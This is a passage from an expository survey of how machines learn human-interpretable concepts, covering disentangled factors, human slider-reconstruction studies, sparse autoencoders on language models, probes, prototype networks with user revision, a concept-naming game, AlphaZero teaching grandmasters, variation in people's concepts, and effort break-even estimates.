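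With partial labels, a person gives the mug's height for a few pictures, and the network finds the direction in which height increases. In the two-factor example, the remaining direction must then be distance. With more factors, the other directions can still be rotated among themselves if only height is labeled, so a person may have to label nearly every factor. This requires much of the effort of teaching the concepts separately.

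A known intervention provides both a pair of observations and a name for the factor that differs between them. If a robot lifts the mug and leaves everything else alone, its action identifies the factor that changed. In more complicated cases, a guarantee of recovering the factors also depends on how they produce the observations and which of them the extra data cover.

Finding the true factors may not be enough, because people's concepts can combine several of them. Sinha and colleagues give the example of "black hair" and "wavy hair", which describe different things about hair. They think GlanceNets makes a strong assumption in matching each concept to a single factor. Their method first learns factors with a β-VAE, then uses labels to learn how the factors combine into concepts. It performed about as well as ordinary concept bottleneck models. Because combining factors can also undo a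 rotation, the labels in the second stage supply information that the unlabelled pictures lacked.

### Asking people to rebuild a picture

Disentanglement scores measure how well a model's dimensions match known factors, but not whether people can understand those dimensions. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested understanding directly in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*. They showed each participant a picture produced by a model, a target picture, and a slider for each of the model's dimensions. The participant moved the sliders until the first picture matched the target closely enough, and could skip a puzzle after trying for a set time. Someone who knows that one slider controls size and another rotation should need only a few movements.

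The researchers used two datasets with five known factors each, one of simple shapes and one of curves made by adding a straight line to a wave. For each dataset, they compared an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE, and a "ground-truth" model whose sliders controlled the real factors. Fifteen online workers tried all three models on the shapes, and another 15 tried them on the curves. Workers had to reach 90% agreement with the target and could skip after 30 seconds.

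| Model | Shapes: MIG | Shapes: puzzles solved | Curves: MIG | Curves: puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.03 | 15% | 0.03 | 34% |
| VAE | 0.09 | 51% | 0.15 | 63% |
| Ground truth | 1.00 | 75% | 1.00 | 83% |

The ground-truth model was much easier to use than the autoencoder (p < 0.0001 for both kinds of picture). Even with perfect factors, people failed to solve about a fifth of the puzzles. The VAE did fairly well despite its low MIG. One participant quickly found sliders for the slope and vertical position of the curves but struggled with the "squiggliness".

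A more conventional test failed to detect these differences. Participants looked at example pictures and guessed whether a hidden dimension had a low, medium or high value. For the curves, in the version with grouped examples, participants answered 81% of questions correctly for the autoencoder and 65% for the ground truth. Participants who thought aloud said they matched pictures without trying to understand the dimension. Some questions about the ground truth were also nearly impossible, because a shape rotated through a full circle looks the same as an unrotated one.

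Ross and colleagues then used handwritten digits, which have no known list of factors. Each of 105 workers tried a single model. With five dimensions, workers solved 38% of the puzzles with the autoencoder, 40% with the VAE, 62% with β-TCVAE, and 73% with a version of β-TCVAE trained with digit labels. Ten students who thought aloud gave the labelled model's dimensions the most consistent names, such as rotation and thickness. With the autoencoder, some gave up on understanding and just moved sliders while watching the match score, which one said took so little thought that they could "hold a conversation" at the same time.

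These results support the view that disentangled models are easier to use, but the support is strongest for the ground-truth models, which people built by hand, and the best digit model, which had labels. The ordinary VAE was hardly better than the autoencoder on digits. The lead of β-TCVAE is promising, but each digit model had only 15 participants, and correcting for the many comparisons lowered the significance threshold to 0.00011. Even the difference in solved puzzles between the labelled model and the autoencoder (p = 0.0006) doesn't meet that threshold.

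The digit study probably understates how hard the worst models were, because it excluded people who solved none of the seven puzzles. For the autoencoder with ten dimensions, only 42% of participants remained, and they solved 35% of the puzzles. Ross and colleagues doubt that anyone could handle a hundred sliders unless only a few mattered at a time.

### Thousands of directions in a language model

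A language model processes each piece of text as a vector of activations, often thousands of numbers long. A single number, or *neuron*, may respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, the *superposition hypothesis*, is that the model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction. This works only if few features are active at a time.

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to recover those directions. It rewrites each vector of activations as a sum of directions d₁, d₂ and so on from a large learned dictionary, plus a constant:

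**reconstruction = z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ + … + constant**

The numbers z₁, z₂ and so on give the strength of each feature and can't be negative. In its standard form, training minimises the following loss:

**loss = ‖activations − reconstruction‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + …)**

The first part rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most strengths at zero. Many newer versions, called TopK, drop the second part and keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths. The dictionaries are large. For Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 directions, 32 times the length of the model's activation vectors.

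Sparsity is the inductive bias that is supposed to determine the axes, as it does in SPoSE's embeddings of objects. In both cases, features that are usually active together, like "plant-related" and "green", are hard to separate.

### Whether different runs find the same features

If a language model had one correct list of features and sparse autoencoders could find it, two autoencoders trained from different random starting points should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by pairing each feature in one autoencoder with its closest partner in another. They counted a feature as shared if its partner was the same for the encoder and the decoder and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

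Only 30% of the 131,000 features learned for Llama 3 8B were shared between runs, compared with 42% of the 32,000 learned for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Across nine Pythia runs, about 35% of the features in a run appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Many features that appeared in only one run still had a clear meaning, so any single run probably misses some features that a person would find useful.

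In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement when they trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the small language model GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. The higher agreement may partly reflect the smaller dictionaries and a more lenient matching rule, which compared only the decoder directions.

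A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so such a match is unlikely to be chance. But "the same feature" is still a loose description, because the 45-degree rotation of the mug's axes would narrowly pass this test.

Gerasimov and colleagues also partly defend sparse autoencoders. They found that removing unstable features barely affected the reconstruction or the language model's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for the difference in how often the two kinds were active. Unstable features responded more often to word fragments and punctuation, while stable ones more often captured phrases and broader meanings.

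The unstable features also tended to lie in the same region of the activation space in every run. To explain this, the researchers built artificial data with 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Different runs found the 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The runs found the same plane but split it into different features, much as a VAE can find the right two dimensions but rotate them.

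This makes the disagreement less arbitrary, but it doesn't help someone who wants to name a particular direction, since that direction may have no counterpart in the next run. Collecting features from several runs and starting a new dictionary from the most stable ones produced more reproducible features with little loss of accuracy. The older type of sparse autoencoder, which uses the penalty in the loss above, was also far more stable, with fewer than 1% of its features unstable, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

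### Testing a label

Nobody can read tens of thousands of features one by one, so researchers usually have another language model name them. Korznikov and colleagues describe a typical way to produce a label and test it:

1. They collect up to 15 passages that activate the feature most strongly.
2. A language model reads them and writes a short description, such as "sentiment terms".
3. They select 100 further passages, of which 50 activate the feature to varying degrees and 50 are random passages that don't.
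4. Another copy of the language model reads the description and predicts which of the 100 passages activate the feature.

The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5. The best sparse autoencoders in this test averaged 0.90. Paulo and Belrose used a similar test on Pythia and found an average of 0.72, with only a quarter of the features above 0.8.

Even 0.90 doesn't mean that a label is reliable in ordinary text, where most features are rarely active. If a feature is active in 10 of 1,000 passages, and predictions from its label are right 90% of the time for both active and inactive passages, they would flag 9 of the 10 active passages and 99 of the 990 inactive ones. Only about 8% of the flagged passages would activate the feature. The random passages are also easy to rule out. A label such as "legal language" could score well for a feature that responds only to court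 citations, because few random passages contain any legal language.

A high score also doesn't show that the language model uses the feature. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. The labels of the restricted versions scored 0.87, and those of the ordinary ones 0.90. The restricted versions also scored close to the ordinary ones on two other common tests, predicting a concept from a single feature (0.69 versus 0.72) and changing one fact in the model without affecting others (0.73 versus 0.72).

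The restricted directions were less random than this may suggest. They could move until their cosine similarity with the starting direction fell to 0.8, so training could add a component up to 0.6 times the length of the whole vector. When the researchers froze the directions, the sparse autoencoder explained 58% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for the ordinary version, and was clearly worse at changing facts. Training evidently improves the autoencoder in ways that the label scores hardly measure.

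As a cleaner control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. The features could still get high label scores, presumably because even a random network gives similar activations to similar words, but very few reappeared in other runs. Checking whether features reappear therefore reveals a failure that the label test misses.

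Artificial data allow a more direct check because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 known directions, some active far more often than others. They tested four types of sparse autoencoder. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most often active, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four explained about 71% of the variation in the data, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features are the right ones.

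### Compared with a probe for one concept

The simplest alternative is to choose a concept, label some examples, and train a probe to predict the concept from the activations. This is concept-by-concept teaching applied to a finished model. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared such probes with sparse autoencoders on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For the sparse autoencoder, they picked up to 128 features that differed most between positive and negative examples and trained a classifier on those. Since both approaches used labels, the comparison tests whether a classifier can learn more from the same labels by using the autoencoder's features.

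They tested whether adding the sparse autoencoder would help someone who already had five standard kinds of probe. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on new data. With plenty of balanced data, they chose the sparse autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

The features did not improve results on average when data were scarce or unbalanced either, though the researchers had expected them to help more there. In direct comparisons, the sparse autoencoder also did worse than an ordinary probe when some labels were wrong, and often when the test examples differed from the training examples, such as by being in another language. For two of these tasks, dropping features that a language model judged irrelevant based on their labels improved the results a little, so the labels carried some useful information.

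Artificial data show a similar gap. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports that probes detected known features with an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best sparse autoencoder. The probes learned from two million sampled activations with correct labels for each feature, far more than a person could provide. The result shows that the activations contained information the sparse autoencoder failed to isolate, but not that a probe would do as well with a few dozen labels.

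### What defenders reply

One reply is that probes and sparse autoencoders provide different information about a network. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) argues this for a network trained on neutrino detector data. A probe could predict how inaccurate an estimated direction would be (with an AUROC of 0.925, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but no single feature of the sparse autoencoder passed the tests for that concept. However, the sparse autoencoder found separate features for two kinds of activity that principal component analysis, an older method that also uses no labels, had combined in one component.

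A dictionary may contain a concept that nobody thought to label, which a probe could not find. This is an advantage in a field where people don't yet know what to look for, but it matters less for a robot whose owner can already say that she cares about her laptop.

Vision models also provide some positive evidence. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that classifiers built on sparse features did better on unfamiliar kinds of images than classifiers built on the original embeddings, except for one older network, ResNet. In the DINOv2 network, 593 sparse features scored above 0.75 on a measure of whether a feature captures a broad category, while none of the original features did. But those 593 were only about one in 800 of the 491,520 features in the dictionaries.

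The critics don't reject the method. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not the idea itself. Kantamneni and colleagues say sparse autoencoders may still be useful for other tasks. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a practical way to divide up the activations rather than as a complete list of what the model uses.

This modest view fits the evidence better than the hope of finding the model's own concepts, at least for the small and older open language models in these experiments. It also means that a feature's label is only a hypothesis. Anyone relying on a label would still have to collect examples of the concept, including rare and borderline ones, and check when the feature is active. They would need much the same examples to train a probe.

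## Correcting and sharing concepts in both directions

Correcting the label on a sparse autoencoder's feature doesn't change the feature itself. *Interactive Disentanglement* (Stammer, Memmel and colleagues, 2021) presents a network that lets a person revise the concepts it has learned. The network sorts pictures into groups and shows the person some members of each group, and the person says whether they have something in common. If they don't, further training can split the group. This revision affects every picture the network receives afterwards, whereas an intervention on a concept bottleneck model corrects one value in one case.

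### Swapping codes between pictures

The network is an autoencoder with a separate branch for each category of concept, such as colour, shape or size. Each branch has several *prototypes*, learned vectors that should each come to represent one value in the category, such as "blue". The branch gives the picture a similarity score for every prototype, with the scores adding up to 1, and then sharpens the scores:

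**code for a prototype = e^(its score/τ) / (sum of e^(score/τ) over all prototypes in the category)**

Suppose a picture's scores for the three prototypes in a category are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With τ at 1, the codes are 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29, so the picture belongs partly to each prototype. With τ at 0.1, they are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and with τ at 0.01, the first code is practically 1. Training lowers τ in steps until each picture has essentially one prototype per category. The decoder receives only the codes, so it must draw all pictures with the same colour prototype in the same typical colour.

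At the start, the prototypes mean nothing and no branch is responsible for colour. The network learns these roles from pairs of pictures. The training data specify which category the two pictures share but not the value, for example that both objects have the same colour, without mentioning blue. With a large dark-blue pentagon and a small light-blue circle, training works as follows:

1. The encoder produces colour, shape and size codes for each picture.
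2. The two pictures swap colour codes.
3. The decoder redraws both pictures from the codes they now have.
4. Training adjusts the whole network to reduce the squared difference, pixel by pixel, between the redrawn pictures and the originals.

If the encoder assigns the two blues to different prototypes and the decoder draws one of those prototypes as red, the pentagon comes out red and the loss is high. Using the same prototype for both blues removes this error. The swap also helps keep the object's size out of the colour code, because otherwise the large pentagon would receive the circle's size along with its colour. Someone has to specify what each pair shares.

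### Revisions by a simulated user

Stammer and colleagues tested the network on drawings of a single centred object. Each object had one of four shapes, one of four colours in varying shades, and one of two sizes, making 32 combinations. The researchers trained the network on 5,000 pairs, with six prototypes per category so that some would be left over, and repeated this from five random starting points. They then trained simple classifiers to predict the combination from the codes. The table shows the classifiers' average accuracy.

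| Model | What it knew about pairs | Decision tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | Nothing | 89.0% | 73.9% |
| VAE | Which categories they shared | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Prototype network, averaging | Which categories they shared | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| Prototype network, swapping | Which categories they shared | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| The same after revision | Which categories they shared | 100% | 100% |

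The main advantage of prototypes is that a person can look at the pictures assigned to one and see whether they belong together. Accuracy is a weaker reason to use them, since the VAE with the same information about pairs came within three percentage points of the swapping network. Swapping was still very important within this design, because when the researchers averaged the encodings of the two pictures instead, accuracy fell and varied enormously between runs.

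The trained networks still made mistakes that a person would want to correct. Some concepts used more than one prototype, and in two runs pentagons and circles shared a prototype. Acting as the user, the researchers looked at one example of each of the 32 combinations, noted which prototypes each concept mainly used, and penalised the network for using the rest. To separate pentagons from circles, they added a penalty that pushed every pentagon in the training set towards an empty prototype.

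The classifiers' accuracy did not reveal that pentagons and circles shared a prototype. It was about 99.9% in all five runs, presumably because small differences in the codes still distinguished the shapes. Someone who looked at the group would notice the two shapes immediately, which is a good reason to show people the groups as well as measure accuracy.

Because all the feedback was simulated, the experiments don't measure how much work revision would be for a real user. A user could quickly see that a group contains two shapes, but the correction depended on knowing which pictures were pentagons. If the four shapes were equally common, about 2,500 of the 10,000 training pictures were pentagons. Stammer and colleagues also assumed that the feedback was valid, but real users' feedback may not be.

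The simulated user could also add concepts. To teach the network half-circles, the researchers assigned them to an empty shape prototype and used another penalty to keep the codes for earlier pictures from changing. They added a new category, whether an object has a white spot, by training a new branch on new pairs while freezing the others. This was easy because the original training had included a spare branch without prototypes, which kept information about the spots before anyone considered them important. A network without that information would have needed more retraining.

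Real scenes would be harder than these drawings. Stammer and colleagues note that their method might need another system to find the objects first, and that comparing pixels may not be enough to learn finer concepts.

### Naming variables by changing the world

The prototype network gives a person groups to name, but many machines represent concepts as numbers on a scale. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) describes naming these numbers as a game. The person has a knob for each of her concepts and a display of the machine's numbers. Turning a knob changes that concept in the world, for example by tilting the mug. If a number changes only when she turns the tilt knob, she can call it "tilt". In the picture puzzles by Ross and colleagues, people did the reverse and changed the machine's numbers.

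Marconato and colleagues set two conditions for a name to be reliable. The variable must depend on only one of her concepts, so that as long as this concept stays fixed, changing anything else leaves the variable alone. It must also either rise or fall steadily as the concept increases, at least on average, so that she can predict what another turn of the knob will do:

**machine variable = μ(one human concept, noise), where μ on average only rises or only falls**

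The variable can therefore decrease as the concept increases, use unfamiliar units or change faster at one end of the scale. Two variables can also track the same concept, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do for temperature.

An invented example shows one success and one failure. Two robots each have a variable for the mug's tilt, equal to the square of the angle divided by 100. One robot also has a steady distance variable, which is 50 minus the distance to the laptop in centimetres. The other has a folded distance variable, which is the gap between that distance and 20 centimetres, whether above or below.

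| Distance to laptop | Tilt | Tilt variable | Steady distance variable | Folded distance variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0° | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| 20 cm | 0° | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 30 cm | 0° | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 cm | 30° | 9 | 40 | 10 |
| 10 cm | 60° | 36 | 40 | 10 |

The game succeeds with the steady variable. The person moves the mug away from the laptop and sees the variable fall from 40 to 30 to 20. When she tilts the mug, only the tilt variable changes. She can safely call the steady variable "closeness to the laptop", even though its scale is odd.

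The folded variable also depends only on distance, so it is perfectly disentangled, but a value of 10 can mean either 10 or 30 centimetres. If she tested only distances between 20 and 40 centimetres, the variable would rise steadily and she would call it "distance". If she then told the robot to keep the variable at 20, the robot could hold the mug 40 centimetres away or directly over the laptop.

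Marconato and colleagues prove that disentanglement is equivalent to their condition that each variable depends on a single concept. Disentanglement doesn't guarantee the steady relationship, so a disentangled representation can still be impossible to name. But it does rule out leakage. For example, a variable that depends only on whether an animal has fur can't help a model distinguish cats from dogs.

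Naming also takes much less work when the variables are reliable. If the person has ten yes-or-no concepts and each variable meets both conditions, she can match them all by changing each variable once. If the variables mix her concepts in some complicated but reversible way, she might have to label all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to recover them.

Some concepts need more than one variable, such as a position stored as an angle and a distance. A person can name the two variables together if she can follow how they change, but Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to define which changes a person can follow. That depends on her knowledge and the limits of her attention. Putting "nose shape" and "sky colour" in the same block of variables, for example, would probably confuse anyone.

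Causal links between concepts also make the game harder. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so turning the temperature knob should move the machine's colour variable as well. A person can identify the colour variable by changing only the colour, for example with paint. But even if both variables have the right names, the machine's model may lack the connection between them, so it might predict that the metal will get hot without changing colour. Reliable names therefore don't ensure that a machine reasons with the concepts as a person does.

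The game is a thought experiment, and Marconato and colleagues did not test it with people. A person can easily move a mug and see which variable changes, but a radiologist can't give a patient a bone spur to do the same. She would need a realistic simulator, or pairs of X-rays that differ in little besides the spur.

She may not need perfect names, though. People often communicate well without agreeing exactly on what their words mean, and names only have to be reliable for the cases that come up. To explain why an apple is ripe, a model needs an accurate concept of "red" but not of "blue".

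### When the machine knows something new

The naming game starts from concepts the person already has. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could also teach her about aspects of the task she is unaware of. It might see a useful tool hidden from her, or know a use for a visible tool that she has never thought of. The robot would show her situations as she observes them, each labelled with its current translation of its features into hers. The two would take turns as teacher until they shared everything that matters for the task. This proposal for future research has not been tested.

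The labels seem better suited to teaching her about the hidden tool. She already knows what "a tool within reach" means, so she can learn from a label when it applies. But a translation into her own features can't convey a new use for a tool. To teach her a new use, the robot would have to label situations with one of its own features, and she would have to work out what those situations have in common.

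Chess grandmasters have learned from a machine in a similar way. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that surpassed human players by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in its activations that people could learn but that human games didn't already contain. The study appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2025. The researchers selected concepts in three steps:

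1. They compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with weaker alternatives, and looked for a direction in its activations that distinguished them. The search favoured directions that used few of the activations.
2. They checked whether each concept was teachable by training a less advanced version of AlphaZero on positions that expressed the concept strongly. The concept passed if this version then chose the stronger version's moves more often in other positions. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
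3. They checked whether the concept was new by trying to rebuild its direction from activations on human games and from activations on AlphaZero's own games. They kept it if AlphaZero's games gave a better match. This removed a further 27.1%.

Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the teachability test, and only about 17 of those would also count as new. Most directions in the activations were evidently useless for teaching, even to another network.

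Four leading grandmasters then practised on positions chosen to illustrate some of the remaining concepts and studied AlphaZero's solutions. All four became better at solving such positions. Their improvement is encouraging because players at this level have presumably already learned most of what they could from ordinary practice. It is also unusual evidence that a person can learn a concept from a network through examples, without anyone naming it first.

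But four players are too few to tell how much other grandmasters would benefit, let alone ordinary players. All four studied the machine's solutions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of practising on difficult positions. The players also volunteered for a study of machine chess, so they may have been more open to unusual moves than other grandmasters.

Finding better moves doesn't prove the players learned AlphaZero's concept, either. They may have learned something more general, such as to consider seriously the kinds of moves that people tend to dismiss. A stricter test would be to show them pairs of new positions, ask which position in each pair expresses the concept more strongly, and compare their answers with AlphaZero's activations.

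The selection steps also have limits. The student in the second step was a version of the same program, so it may easily learn concepts that a person can't. The third step compares a concept with games people have played, which don't show everything people understand.

This kind of teaching would be harder to justify in the home. A chess concept is worth learning if it leads to better moves, but there is no similar test for what someone should want from her robot. The robot can usefully point out a cable she hasn't noticed. But if it has learned to value a lit desk, it should probably ask whether she cares about the lamp instead of teaching her to.

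### Which person the machine should match

A machine can match one person's concepts and still confuse another person. Marconato and colleagues give the example of the word "intraepithelial" in a medical explanation, which may be essential to a doctor but meaningless to a patient. They also criticise their own earlier GlanceNets for matching the factors that produced the data instead of the user's concepts. An apple looks ripe because of biological processes that few people understand, while most people judge ripeness by redness. A colour-blind person may need a different concept.

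People can mean different things even by familiar words. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked people how similar various animals or politicians were and which features they had. The researchers grouped participants by their patterns of answers, without fixing the number of groups in advance. A sample is likely to miss rare groups, so they estimated the total with a method ecologists use to work out how many species live in an area from the ones they have found. They concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning in the population.

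Medical Xpress (2023) reports that participants disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Most agreed that Donald Trump is rich and not humble, but they disagreed about whether he is interesting.

Some of this disagreement may not be about the noun. Two people who disagree about whether seals are graceful may have the same idea of a seal but different ideas of grace, and whether a politician is interesting is partly a matter of taste. The number of variants also depends on how different two patterns of answers must be to count as separate. A machine that learns from people's judgements will still pick up these differences, whatever their cause.

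If a word had ten equally common variants, two people chosen at random would share one 10% of the time. With thirty, this would fall to about 3%. Real variants are unlikely to be equally common, which makes a match more likely, but it would still be unwise to assume that two members of a household mean the same thing by a word.

Averaging people's answers may not help. Marti and colleagues cite a 1963 warning that the "average person" in a study may not resemble any actual participant. If one person counts a mug as near the laptop within 20 centimetres and another within 60, a robot that uses 40 will be wrong for both.

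Suppose one person teaches a robot "distance from the laptop" and her flatmate then uses it. She meant the straight-line distance, but he means the horizontal distance, because a mug high above the laptop can still spill on it. When the mug is on the table 30 centimetres to the side, the two distances are the same. If the robot lifts the mug by 40 centimetres, the straight-line distance rises to 50 while the horizontal distance stays at 30. The robot may then treat the mug as safe even though he doesn't.

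He could discover this by playing the naming game with the feature she taught. If the feature's value changes when he lifts the mug straight up, it depends on height as well as on his idea of distance, and he should teach the robot a feature of his own. If they disagreed only about how many centimetres count as near, the feature would still rise steadily with his concept, so he could keep it and change the threshold or the weight, which takes much less work.

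But he may not think to check. Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019) report in *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings* that people are unaware that others don't always share their concepts, and the 2023 study found the same bias. A name like "distance from the laptop" could make him even less likely to check, because the meaning seems obvious. A robot could help by showing each new user a few examples near the boundary of a concept before relying on it.

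Starting again for every user would take a lot of effort. Marconato and colleagues suggest training a model on general labels first, then adjusting it with a few labels from each user. This saves effort if the general labels contain most of the information needed to recover the user's concepts. In the flatmate's case, the general labels would have to include both height and horizontal distance, because no adjustment can recover his concept from the straight-line distance alone.

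They also suggest asking only about the concepts that match worst, but nobody yet knows how to identify these without a full set of labels from the user. Another possibility is to compare how concepts relate to one another. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a 2002 method that finds which concepts in two systems correspond without being given any matches in advance. A robot could use a similar method to suggest which of one person's features another might recognise, though the second person would still have to test the suggestions.

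## How the approaches compare on effort, accuracy and interpretability

The table compares the seven approaches on who chooses the concepts, what people have to do, and what can go wrong.

| Approach | Who chooses the concepts | What the person does | How effort grows with the number of concepts | Does a dimension have a fixed meaning? | If a concept is missing or badly taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
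| Feature traces | The user | Leads the robot through about ten movements per feature | In proportion | Yes, the user decides it before teaching | The robot changes the wrong weight or plans with a distorted feature |
| Cheaper single concepts | The user | Answers a few hundred yes-or-no questions, or marks variables | In proportion, with less work per concept | Yes | Early mistakes spread to thousands of automatic labels, or a list drifts away from its name |
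| Concept bottleneck models | The designer | Labels every concept in every training example | In proportion, with a lot of work per concept | In name, but leakage can add other information | The listed concepts absorb the missing information |
| Concepts from a language model | The language model | Checks the phrases and, ideally, a sample of the scores | Slowly, unless someone checks the scores | The phrase is fixed, but the score may not match it | The model relies on values that don't mean what their names suggest |
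| Similarity queries | Nobody explicitly | Says which two of three paths are most alike | Unknown, but more features probably need more answers | No, because the embedding can rotate | A feature that rarely affects the answers hardly appears |
| Factors without human labels | The algorithm | Names the dimensions after training | With the number of dimensions to name | Often not, and it can change between runs | The concept may have no dimension of its own |
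| Prototypes with revision | The designer, then the user | Looks at groups of pictures and corrects them | With the number of groups and mistakes | Yes, if the revision succeeds | Two concepts can share a group without lowering accuracy |

Joint training doesn't necessarily reduce human effort. A bottleneck model learns all its concepts in one training run, but people still have to label each concept, so twice as many concepts take twice as much labelling. To save effort, a method needs either human input that teaches several concepts at once, such as judgments about which examples are similar, or a machine that does the labelling.

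The 2024 review by Bobu and colleagues concludes that more structure in a representation gives better alignment but always takes more human effort. A designer can mostly choose whether that effort goes into collecting more task data, building the representation, or finding a good *proxy task*, an exercise (such as rebuilding a picture) that should make the network learn something useful.

### How many concepts it takes to break even

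Suppose separate teaching takes s minutes per concept. Joint learning takes U minutes at the start, however many concepts there are, and then v minutes to check and name each one. For n concepts, the costs are:

**separate teaching = s × n**

**joint learning = U + v × n**

The two are equal when (s − v) × n = U, so the break-even number is:

**n\* = U / (s − v)**

Above this number, joint learning is cheaper. If checking a concept takes at least as long as teaching it, joint learning never catches up.

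No single study provides all three numbers, so the table combines figures from several studies with some assumptions.

| Quantity | Fast teaching | Slow teaching | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 10 minutes | 45 minutes | Fast: 500 yes-or-no labels at one expert's measured speed. Slow: the upper limit per feature in *Context Matters*, assumed to apply here |
| U | 450 minutes | 450 minutes | 1,000 similarity answers, as in the simulations. Assumed: 27 seconds each, and enough for any number of concepts |
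| v | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | Assumed |
| n\* | 90 | 11.25 | Calculated |

The 27 seconds comes from the robot-signal study by Dennler and colleagues, and comparing three arm movements could well take longer.

With these numbers, joint learning takes less effort from 12 concepts upwards if teaching is slow, but only from 91 if teaching is fast. The second figure is very sensitive to v because s and v are close. A 2-minute check lowers the break-even number to about 56, and an 8-minute check raises it to 225.

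A thorough check could take even longer. Labelling 340 examples of a concept at an assumed 3 seconds each takes 17 minutes, longer than the fast teacher needs to teach it. But separately taught concepts also need checking, as the novices' noisy feature traces showed. If both kinds of concept need the same check, the checking time v appears in both totals and cancels out. The break-even number is then U / s, which is 45 for fast teaching and 10 for slow teaching.

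The weakest assumption is that U stays the same as concepts are added. The simulations used 1,000 answers to teach only four features. Teaching those four separately would take 40 to 180 minutes, compared with 470 for joint learning. More features would presumably need more answers, and Bobu and colleagues point out that the questions would also get harder because more features could conflict.

If every feature needed another 250 answers, each would take 112.5 minutes before any checking, and joint learning would never break even. With slow teaching and a 5-minute check, joint learning would need fewer than 89 answers per feature to compete. That may be realistic in simple settings. On the five-by-five grid, embeddings trained on 100 answers, or 25 for each of the four features, predicted preferences about as well as those trained on 1,000.

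Ten people could split the similarity questions and spend only 45 minutes each, but they could also all use a feature that one of them teaches. If they share the checking as well, the time each person spends falls by the same factor under both approaches, and the break-even number doesn't change. Sharing favours joint learning only if people can't use each other's features, like the flatmates who meant different things by distance. An embedding built from everyone's answers might not suit such people either.

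For a bottleneck model with human labels, U is close to zero because nearly all the work is labelling. Assuming 3 seconds per label, labelling one concept in all 11,788 bird photographs takes 9.8 hours. The method by Debole and colleagues needed labels for only 340 images, or 17 minutes per concept. Either way, the effort grows with the number of concepts, as it does in separate teaching, even though the model learns its concepts jointly.

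### Labelled concepts and disentangled factors

*Is Disentanglement All You Need?* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of learning concepts from simple computer-drawn pictures. One dataset, dSprites, contains white figures that vary in shape, size, rotation and position. The other, shapes3D, contains coloured 3D objects against coloured walls and floors. The main measure was how often a method predicted a concept's value correctly, averaged over all concepts.

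They tested three methods in detail:

- A concept bottleneck model learned all the concepts together from labels.
- A weakly supervised VAE learned from pairs of pictures that differed in only a few factors. A classifier then predicted the concepts from the VAE's dimensions.
- A method called CME predicted the concepts from the activations of a network that had already learned a task. It used only 500 labelled pictures.

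The bottleneck model and the VAE both needed annotations for almost 40% of the training pictures before their average accuracy rose above 60%. The training pictures came from a reduced version of dSprites with 36,864 pictures, so 40% would be up to about 14,700. Guessing would average 15% accuracy on the five concepts that vary, so 60% is much better than chance but still leaves many errors. Overall, the bottleneck model needed less data than the VAE, probably because its training directly rewards correct concepts.

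The VAE also had trouble with what Kazhdan and colleagues call quiet concepts. A concept is *loud* if changing it alters the picture a lot, and *quiet* if changing it alters the picture only a little. Since a VAE learns by rebuilding pictures, it gains most from getting the loud concepts right. To test this, the researchers made two versions of dSprites, each with four horizontal and four vertical positions. The positions were next to each other in one version and far apart in the other, which made position louder. When the positions were far apart, the VAE learned the other concepts much less well, while the bottleneck model was far less affected.

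In another test, shapes were either green or a second colour, which was purple, blue or turquoise. How well the methods learned colour depended strongly on which pair they saw. If each colour is a point with red, green and blue coordinates between 0 and 1, purple is 1.73 from green, blue is 1.41 and turquoise is 0.85. In the coffee example, switching on the desk lamp changes nearly every pixel, while tilting the mug changes only a few. A network that learns by rebuilding pictures would therefore probably learn about the lamp first.

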